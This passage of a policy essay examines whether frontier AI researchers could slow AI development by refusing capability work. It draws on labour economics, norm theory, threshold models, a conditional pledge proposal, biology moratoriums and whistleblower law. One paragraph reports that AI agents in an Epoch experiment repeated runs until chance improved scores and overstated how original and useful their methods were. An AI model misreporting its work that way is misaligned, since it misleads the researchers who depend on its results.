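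1 − (1 − q(1 − r))^a

When a is 1, losing 10% of the labour costs 10% of the pace. When a is 0, it costs nothing.

If a fifth of the researchers refuse and the company replaces half of them, its research labour falls by 10%. With a = 0.5, its research slows by about 5%, so a year's work takes about 20 days longer. With a = 0.1, it slows by about 1%, which adds about four days.

| Share who refuse (q) | Share replaced (r) | Lost pace if a = 0.5 | Lost pace if a = 0.1 |
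|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 68% | 21% |

The bottom row is close to what OpenAI's board faced in November 2023, when more than nine in ten employees threatened to leave. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the value of *a*. The formula also wrongly treats researchers as interchangeable.

### Lost knowledge and replacements

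A few researchers matter far more than the rest. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI hiring, quotes a headhunter who says only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. These people know the "recipe" for a model, such as its size, the mix of data and the tricks that make training work. Much of this knowledge comes from failed experiments, and a single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing. Headhunters gain by making talent sound scarce, but a ByteDance recruiter also said the company's 2024 list of core researchers had only a few hundred names. If such people are 2% of a company's researchers but contribute 20% of the research, q can reach 0.2 with very few refusals.

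Researchers' knowledge usually stays in the industry when they quit, because people who leave one AI company often join another. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, announced her departure on 27 July 2026. Two days later, news emerged that she was joining OpenAI to lead its research on AI that improves itself. Some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor during the job interview, according to 智能涌现. A researcher who protests by moving to a rival therefore speeds up the rival while slowing the company they left.

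OpenAI's recent history suggests that r is high for ordinary departures. Zhong (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界*, reports that about 50 OpenAI researchers and engineers moved to Anthropic or Meta within a year, and that nine of the company's eleven founders have left. OpenAI still trained GPT-6 Astra. Sudden departures are probably harder to absorb. When Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote an internal memo comparing the loss to a home robbery.

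Refusing a single project may achieve even less, because a company can shift its resources to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example involving chips rather than people. In August 2026 new security rules restricted experiments on Astra, and the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. A similar shift happens when a researcher moves from one capability project to another in the same company.

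### Higher pay for work people consider wrong

If many people think a job is immoral, an employer should have to pay more to fill it. Schneider, Brun and Weber first tested this with Swiss wages in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024). They compared pay across industries with people's ratings of how immoral those industries were, allowing for differences in age, experience and other characteristics. Wages were 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on the industries and raters. Weapons and tobacco companies might pay more for other reasons, so the researchers also created labour markets in a laboratory.

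Schneider and colleagues' first experiment had 240 participants. In each market, six people competed over 15 rounds for jobs with simulated employers. Some markets offered honest work, recommending a good option to a client. The others offered dishonest work, recommending the only one of ten options that cost the client money and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. An earlier dice game had identified the participants who would lie for money at someone else's expense. These participants offered to do the dishonest work in 91% of rounds, while the others, whom the researchers classed as more moral, offered to do it in 62%.

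Because of these refusals, employers filled an average of fewer than four dishonest jobs per round, while the honest markets settled at six. Dishonest jobs also paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than honest ones, whose wage settled near 2.9 francs. The premium persisted even though the people who refused could see others earning it.

In the second experiment, each market needed four workers to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls. Refusing the job couldn't reduce the harm, because simulated workers filled any vacancies. But a worker could pay 0.2 francs to move 0.4 francs instead of 0.6, so anyone who cared only about the consequences should have applied for the job and paid to move the smaller amount. The more moral participants still applied less often, in 79% of cases compared with 97% for the others. The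 job ended up paying about 60% more than an equivalent one that moved money to the gun-safety charity.

The laboratory premium would make little difference to a frontier company. Zhong puts the average stock award at OpenAI at about $1.5 million, and mentions reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years for top researchers, though people involved have disputed some of the largest figures. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1.5 million each and has Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year. Raising their pay by 10% would cost $150 million, or about 0.2% of revenue, and doubling it would cost about 2%. A company that rich will run out of suitable people to hire long before it runs out of money to pay them.

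Most AI researchers also don't see capability work as comparable to defrauding a charity. They trust the leading AI companies much more than they trust the military, and a company with a good reputation may attract people without paying a premium. Zhong reports that the talent-data firm SignalFire found OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. Anthropic's emphasis on safety may explain part of this, and its rapidly rising valuation probably explains some of it too, since 新智元 quotes Amodei warning staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission.

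### Who is left after a refusal

The people who refuse are likely to be the most worried, so if they leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. A company might have 100 researchers, 30 of whom would object to a reckless training run. If 20 of the 30 leave and the company hires ten replacements, only one of whom shares their concern, it will have 90 researchers and 11 potential objectors. That is 10% fewer researchers but nearly two-thirds fewer people who might resist later.

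Schneider and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Across the harmful job and its beneficial equivalent, the participants classed as more moral paid for the better outcome in 40% of cases, and the others in 16%. But people who took the harmful job chose the better outcome 17 percentage points more often than people who took the beneficial one. Higher pay may have made them more willing to bear the cost, or they may have wanted to make amends. A replacement will therefore not necessarily be careless. Nor will a conscientious insider necessarily act, since even the more moral participants usually kept the 0.2 francs.

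### Does automation end researchers' bargaining power?

Automated AI research makes the company less dependent on people and makes them easier to replace. If agents could do nine-tenths of the refusers' work and *a* fell to 0.1, a refusal by a fifth of the researchers would slow research by only 0.2%.

The companies' reports show how quickly agents have taken over routine work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation, and said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates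 the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI roughly quadrupled their output.

Hours are a poor basis for estimating a, because an hour spent choosing an experiment may matter more than a day spent running it. Dividing the work by hours would give people a share of 1 in 4.1, or 24%, at OpenAI. But high-level planning is still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

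Independent tests suggest that agents are much better at carrying out research than at inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reports overstated how original and useful the methods were, so the researchers had to check every result.

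AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models also fell short of the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems.

These limits may not last. Anthropic tested models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked them for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes, this does not mean Claude has better judgement in general, but the improvement took only five months. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from many small experiments rather than rare insights. If so, agents without much originality could still do a large part of the work.

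For now, automation is concentrating bargaining power in fewer people. As agents take over coding and routine experiments, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. The company could then lose a hundred programmers without much delay but struggle without the ten people who decide which experiments to run. People in that position are usually senior and own a lot of shares, so they may be the least likely to refuse. But they can afford to leave, and they know the most about what the company is doing.

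Checking agents' work is another bottleneck, but a company that loses the people who check its experiments can either slow down or check less. If it checks less, the refusal barely slows it and makes its models more dangerous.

Refusal will therefore matter for some time, but its effect on pace may be much smaller by 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its two thresholds for automated research by late 2027. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model has crossed neither. Companies still need people to build the automated researcher, so refusing that work would delay the point at which refusals stop mattering. But a 5% loss of pace would delay a deadline 15 months away by only three and a half weeks.

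### Whether to stay or leave

People who worry about AI disagree about whether working at a frontier company helps. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that even safety researchers do more harm than good there. Their presence helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products. And a manager can tell safety staff to work on something else, and they must comply or lose their jobs.

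80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, replied that a job at an AI company, including some jobs outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another participant in the discussion argued that if a careful person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The company will still claim to care about safety, but fewer people inside will mean it. He thought even capability jobs were probably worth taking, because engineers may see projects that the safety team does not, and managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone whose whole job is safety.

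Both sides have some evidence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT a success, supports Ellen's point about products. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) supports staying, since it reports that elite researchers are leading a rebellion within their companies, which they could not have done if they had already left.

Keeping a potential objector at the company is valuable only if they would object. Suppose ten worried employees know about a dangerous training run, and each has an independent 10% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If six of them have left, it falls to 34%, and that drop could easily matter more than a 5% slowdown. But if none of the ten would ever speak up, their staying gives the company labour and credibility without providing any protection. Someone who takes a capability job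 so that they can object should therefore be able to say in advance what would make them do so. They also need to learn of the danger in time, and companies may restrict that knowledge to a few senior staff.

### When everyone uses the replacement argument

Each researcher can be right that someone else would do their work if they refused, even when the company couldn't replace all of them. Suppose a company has 200 key researchers, and 20 equally good outsiders are willing to join. If ten researchers refuse, the company replaces them all and loses no pace. Each of the ten could correctly say that refusing made no difference. But if 100 refuse, the company can replace only a fifth of them. With a = 0.5, it loses about 23% of its pace. The replacement rate r depends on how many people refuse, so an individual who treats it as fixed will underestimate how much a large group can slow the company.

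*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a researcher who thinks OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without them, so they may as well take the salary. It also quotes Musk explaining his decision to compete in AI by saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". If Anyone Builds It suggests that many people who build AI have simply become used to the danger, and that this reasoning is probably not their main motive. But to the extent that people do reason this way, they help make the prediction come true.

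The argument about careful people has a further problem when staff at every company use it. Researchers at OpenAI may stay because they distrust Google, while researchers at Google stay because they distrust OpenAI, but they can't both be working for the more careful company. Each group also speeds up its own employer, which gives the other group another reason to stay. The argument works best for someone who would do the job differently from their replacement, for example by insisting on a test the replacement would skip, and badly for someone who would only write the same code a little better.

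### When rivals are only months behind

A close rival limits how much a refusal can delay superintelligence. Suppose the leading company would build superintelligence in 24 months and its rival in 27. A refusal that cuts the leader's pace by 5% moves its date to 25.3 months. The leader still finishes first, so superintelligence arrives the full 1.3 months later. If the refusal cuts the leader's pace by 20%, the leader needs 30 months and the rival finishes first, at 27. Superintelligence then arrives only three months later, and a different company builds it. In that case the refusal does more harm than good if the rival is much more reckless, but may do more good than harm if the two are equally careful.

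The effect of a refusal also depends on where the researchers go. In the 5% case, a fifth of the leader's researchers leave and it replaces half of them. If half of those who left joined a rival of the same size, the rival's labour would rise by 10%. With a = 0.5, the rival would finish in about 25.7 months, and the leader's three-month advantage would shrink to about two weeks. Both companies would then have more reason to cut corners. If the same share of researchers refused at both companies and left the industry, the leader would finish in 25.3 months and the rival in 28.5, so the leader would keep its advantage.

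## How researchers could come to share a norm of refusal

A refusal works best when researchers at all the leading companies join in, but few people want to go first. Premise 5 therefore depends on what researchers expect of one another.

### What researchers expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by two kinds of expectation, which she and Sontuoso describe in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they think others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A commuter queues for a bus because the others queue and would glare at anyone who pushed in. If the others all started pushing, the same commuter would probably push too.

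Suppose that refusing to work on a reckless training run would leave a researcher 10 points worse off in pay and prospects, and that working on it while colleagues refused would leave the researcher 15 points worse off through shame and lost respect. The researcher is then better off refusing if colleagues refuse, and working on the run otherwise. Bicchieri argues that a norm can in this way turn a conflict between self-interest and the common good into a coordination problem like the stag hunt. But people go back to pursuing their own interests once they stop expecting enough others to comply.

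Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with a stranger, to test which expectation matters more. They gave participants information about what other players had done, what other players thought people ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, participants' choices followed what they expected others to do, and their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant further effect. This is discouraging for open letters, which mainly tell researchers what their colleagues think.

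A group can also carry on with something most of its members privately dislike. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Psychologists call this kind of misjudgment pluralistic ignorance. If 60 of a company's 100 researchers would like to slow down but all 100 keep working, each of the 60 sees 99 busy colleagues and may conclude that hardly anyone else wants to slow down.

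Contracts can make it harder for researchers to speak out about risks. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff are challenging a clause that forbids them from ever disparaging the company. They fear the clause could silence warnings about AI risks. Google says it will ease the terms for new hires.

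Researchers now know more about each other's fears than they did a year ago. Schulman wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the number of signatures as evidence that support was greater than people had assumed. By September, Axios was describing a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go. But the signers asked only for the option of slowing down, so their signatures don't show how many researchers would stop work. Pluralistic ignorance about the danger has probably shrunk, but researchers still lack the empirical expectation that their colleagues would refuse, which a norm of refusal needs.

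### How a few refusals could spread

A few people who refuse might persuade others to join them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Thresholds depend on what people stand to lose as well as what they believe. He expected untenured teachers, for example, to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would. A researcher whose visa depends on the job would tend to have a higher threshold than one who has sold enough shares to retire.

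Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there.

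The two crowds are almost identical and would be hard to distinguish with a survey. The lack of any mass refusal at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that researchers would not join one.

If a share r of the group has acted so far, the share acting in the next period is F(r), the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people join. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the wider spread supplies enough people with low thresholds to bring in the rest.

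Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note in *Threshold Models Revised* that even a group with a strong interest in acting can wait in frustration for somebody to begin, while a less interested group with evenly spread thresholds mobilises completely. They also found that a little randomness in behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If one of them joins on impulse, the other follows, and the riot spreads to everyone.

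In these models, everybody can see how many people have acted. But researchers who object often move quietly to another project, and people outside their team may not notice, so their objection does little to prompt others to act.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority could change what a group does. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added participants of their own, who kept using a different name.

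The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, the confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other. In the groups with fewer confederates, only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name by the end. In all five groups with more confederates, most people adopted it. In one pair, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

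This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of a company's researchers could establish a norm of refusal. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and in their model the threshold changes with how many past interactions people remember. Players also earned the same amount whichever name everyone used, whereas a researcher who refuses capability work gives something up even if all the others refuse. The other players could not remove the confederates, but a company can dismiss researchers who keep refusing and replace at least some of them.

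### A pledge that waits for others

A conditional pledge could spare researchers from having to go first. In Granovetter's second crowd, only one person riots. If everyone in it were asked to promise to act once 50 people had made the same promise, the 50 people with the lowest thresholds could all sign, because each needs at most 49 others to act. Once those 50 act, the person with a threshold of 50 joins, then the next, until everyone has joined.

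*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, applies this idea to AI companies. Its author took some inspiration from the mirror-life scientists. The plan starts with surveying frontier company staff on whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why.

If enough researchers were interested, the organisers would build a secure website. Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret and publish the number of signers at each company, identifying the company by a letter, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". Signers could then see how close the trigger was and prepare for it.

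The site would publish the signers' names once at least N employees at every company had signed, and the signers would then stop capability work for at least K months. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep working but only on safety. The proposal does not set N or K. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

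Choosing N is difficult. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, K is three months, and the company replaces nobody who stops. If 50 researchers stop and research depends on people as much as in the earlier examples (a = 0.5), research slows by about 2.5%, and the company loses about two days' progress. If 500 stop, it loses about 26 days. A low N could therefore work only as a signal to the public and to governments, though that is a large part of what the author wants. An N high enough to slow research much might never be reached.

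Requiring signatures at every company reassures researchers that they won't hand the lead to a rival, but it also lets the company with the least worried researchers block the plan. If each of the seven companies had an independent 70% chance of reaching N signatures, the chance that all of them would is about 8%. One reader of the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need help from staff at xAI.

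The author has no real solution to the problem of verification. The organisers must confirm that a signer works at Google, say, without Google finding out, and the author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without risk. A leak could get people dismissed before enough others had signed to protect them. False signatures might be just as harmful, since they could set off the trigger early and expose real signers when fewer colleagues had signed than they believed. The survey alone would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

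Signers could lose their jobs even if the plan worked, and some would also risk losing the right to stay in the country. According to the proposal, about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere. Some now have permanent residence, but those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Changes in the law could reduce these risks.

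Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek might face more government scrutiny and punishments beyond dismissal, and China has fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. Leaving the two companies out would raise the chance of reaching the trigger from 8% to 17% in the example above. But some Western researchers might then refuse to sign, because they fear competition from China more than from each other.

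The pledge also relies on people keeping their word, since signers have to do little until the trigger. *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives a discouraging example. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. The writer persuaded him to back Anthropic publicly against the Pentagon, but doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own military agreement, and notes that he still works at Google. This is one person's account of what a colleague may have done in private, and Dean may not think the agreement breaks his pledge. Vague promises leave room for that kind of disagreement, and "capability work" is at least as vague as "support".

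An organiser could encourage people to sign the pledge by promising to pay the signatories if too few signed, in what economists call a dominance assurance contract. Signing would then make sense even for somebody who expected the pledge to fail. But the payment would also attract people who had no intention of stopping.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had taken up the proposal, and its author had said from the start that they could not lead it. The author argued that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. But a failed pledge would show this only if researchers had a real chance to sign it.

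A trade union could solve the verification problem in a more familiar way, because an official count can establish how many people support it without anyone having to trust a website. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to confirm that they had enough support at Google DeepMind to trigger a ballot. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that the organisers want an agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects for ethical reasons. But the union would cover only roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people at one company in one country, and the organisers mainly want to refuse military and surveillance work.

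### Two moratoriums in biology

Biologists have twice agreed to hold back from research they considered dangerous. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

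The researchers therefore gave up some experiments for about seven months and accepted stricter conditions afterwards. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. A biologist who ignored them could lose their laboratory's funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet.

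The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria gave up a more distant goal. On 12 December 2024 they published a 299-page technical report in which, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), they asked funders not to support mirror-life research and scientists to pause it. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria, as the genomics institute JCVI notes, but nobody was close. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years.

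Funders are again the most practical enforcers. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and China all paid for mirror-life projects in the past, some as recently as 2019. Several US funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and Ireland (2026) knows of no group that is still trying. Some of those who wrote the warning nevertheless argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", and that if the technology became feasible, it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

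The mirror-life scientists also have trouble deciding which research to rule out. Some biologists make mirror-image proteins because these could become longer-lasting medicines, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both kinds of research are useful, but together they could show how to build a mirror cell. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to build one was growing. Not everyone wants a ban. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes possible uses in medicine and data storage. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (University of Kent), the organisers of a workshop on mirror life argue for treating it as a "learning technology".

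| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers give up | Some experiments for about seven months | A goal at least ten years away | Their present work, and often valuable shares |
| Who pays for the research | Mostly public funders | Mostly public funders | Investors and customers |
| Who could enforce restraint | NIH, through its grants | Funders, by refusing grants | The companies, unless governments step in |
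| What colleagues elsewhere can see | Most results, once published | Most results, once published | Finished models, but few details of training |

Money is the largest difference. A biologist who gave up mirror bacteria could win a grant for something else. In AI, the organisations that could punish a researcher for breaking a norm of refusal are the companies that profit from the breach. Berg drew a similar lesson in *Nature* in 2008, advising scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

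Secrecy weakens the empirical expectation, because a frontier company can train a model for months without telling anyone outside, and researchers at its rivals cannot see whether their counterparts have refused anything. Biologists had less reason to break the 1974 moratorium in secret, because they would have had trouble publishing the results. However, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from a government that wants to find them, whereas a mirror cell might one day need only a well-equipped laboratory.

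### Codes, stigma and the motives of researchers

The biologists wanted to hold back, and the funders' rules then made it harder for anyone who disagreed to go ahead. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes these two types of measure. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, are meant to get AI researchers to choose safer designs even if they don't want to. Intrinsic measures are meant to make them want to, for example by building social norms or using messengers whom researchers respect.

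Baum thinks people concentrate too much on extrinsic measures, whose success often depends on intrinsic motives. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work because owners accept them, even though the police hardly ever enforce them. A rule can also backfire. Some people believe that banning flag burning in the United States would lead to more of it, because burning a flag would become a protest against censorship. A limit on training runs would likewise work much better if researchers thought it was fair, because they would be the first to know about a violation and the best able to find a way round the limit. Baum takes his examples from other fields because few people had studied how to motivate AI researchers, so his argument is plausible but unproven for AI.

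Professional bodies try to supply such motives through written codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, tells its members to avoid harm and to report signs of risks that might cause it. The ACM can expel members who break its code, but this is a mild threat. AI researchers can work without a licence or ACM membership, whereas doctors who lose their medical licence cannot practise.

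Codes may not influence decisions much either. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the ACM's code answered no differently from the rest. Bicchieri's account suggests that this is because a code states what a profession approves of, but gives a developer who has never seen a colleague refuse anything no reason to expect that colleagues will.

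A code written for frontier AI could at least make refusals easier to recognise. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and researchers, has listed rating research by its level of risk and reconciling academic norms with industrial ones among the unsolved problems. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of a US biosecurity advisory board, offers a possible model from biology. They want scientists to ask, before a dangerous experiment, whether it addresses a problem that humanity needs to solve and whether a group has carefully weighed its benefits and risks. An AI researcher could ask the same about a training run, and refuse to work on it if nobody had weighed them. The board members warn, however, that informed people often disagree about such questions because the answers depend on their values.

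Approval and disapproval from outside could also change what researchers want to do. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) urges scientists to develop ethical norms together and to draw attention to the AI developers who keep them. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicts a much harsher reaction, in which lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence could lead the public to treat AI researchers as evil. He thinks researchers would be unusually vulnerable because they are used to high status and could move to other well-paid careers, such as cybersecurity and games. Investors might leave as well.

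Public opposition has begun to organise. Campaigners called a walkout for 20 October 2026, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Public Citizen and National Nurses United among the partners. This is still very far from the stigma Miller describes, in which landlords refuse to rent to AI researchers and spouses divorce them.

Readers of Miller's essay doubted that disapproval could become strong enough to matter, because the expected profits from AI are enormous, at least one government will probably want it for national security, and the field is hard to define. One reader also pointed out that the backlash would probably start over misuse of today's narrower systems, so it might not address the danger from a superintelligence.

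Stigma could make the remaining researchers less careful. Miller himself observes that controversial fields such as behaviour genetics are left with unusually disagreeable and thick-skinned people because others quit or never joined. In AI, stigma could leave a company with fewer potential objectors, as resignations do. Those who stayed might react to being called monsters by ignoring their critics.

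Condemning a particular act would probably do less damage than condemning a whole profession. The mirror-life scientists condemned creating one kind of organism, not the rest of synthetic biology, so a biologist could refuse to create it and keep a career. The nearest equivalent in AI might be to condemn training a more capable model when the company cannot reliably monitor its current one. Researchers could refuse to do that without leaving the field, provided they could agree on what counts as reliable monitoring.

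## Contracts and laws that change the incentives

A researcher who warns the public about a dangerous project, or refuses to work on it, can lose a job, shares and sometimes a visa. A company that goes ahead with the project keeps most of the profit while other people bear most of the risk. Contracts and laws can change both sets of incentives, but those already in force do more to protect people who report a danger than to make companies slow down.

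### Agreements that silence staff

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, which explained why few former employees had done so in public. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

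Her second report, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes the pressure to sign, to which most people gave in. In two cases, people had seven days to decide. When another former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that it could prevent him from selling them.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reports that Vox then questioned his account, citing incorporation documents Altman had signed in April 2023. OpenAI soon promised not to cancel any vested shares. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also released former staff from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement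 Clauses* (2024), this freed most of them.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, and making it costs the company almost nothing. Someone with $3 million in shares who sees a 10% chance of losing them over a single critical interview faces an expected loss of $300,000.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff speak publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last promise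 is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide when the channels had failed. The letter had no legal force, and a company that adopts its principles can later drop them.

In the autumn of 2026, Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, decided to ignore the company's lifetime ban on criticism. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she had always been prepared to be fired for her activism but found the risk of Google suing her "different".

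In early November a Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. Google had already removed the lifetime extension from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but employees wanted it removed from the old ones too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one as saying that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people". By 1 December the company was looking to amend the old contracts, Steinhorn reports. The change would help former staff, but current staff might have to resign before they could criticise Google freely.

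Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that critics inside a company can misjudge a risk or lack the full context. That is a good reason to have their claims checked independently, not to silence them.

### Which warnings the law protects

The signers of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. Some newer rules also cover dangers that involve no illegal activity.

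| Rules | Status | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State or federal authorities, or managers |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Authorities, Congress or managers |
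| European Union rules | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| United Kingdom rules | In force since 1999 | Workers, including former ones | Danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of a legal duty, if reporting is in the public interest | The employer or regulators, and the public under stricter conditions |

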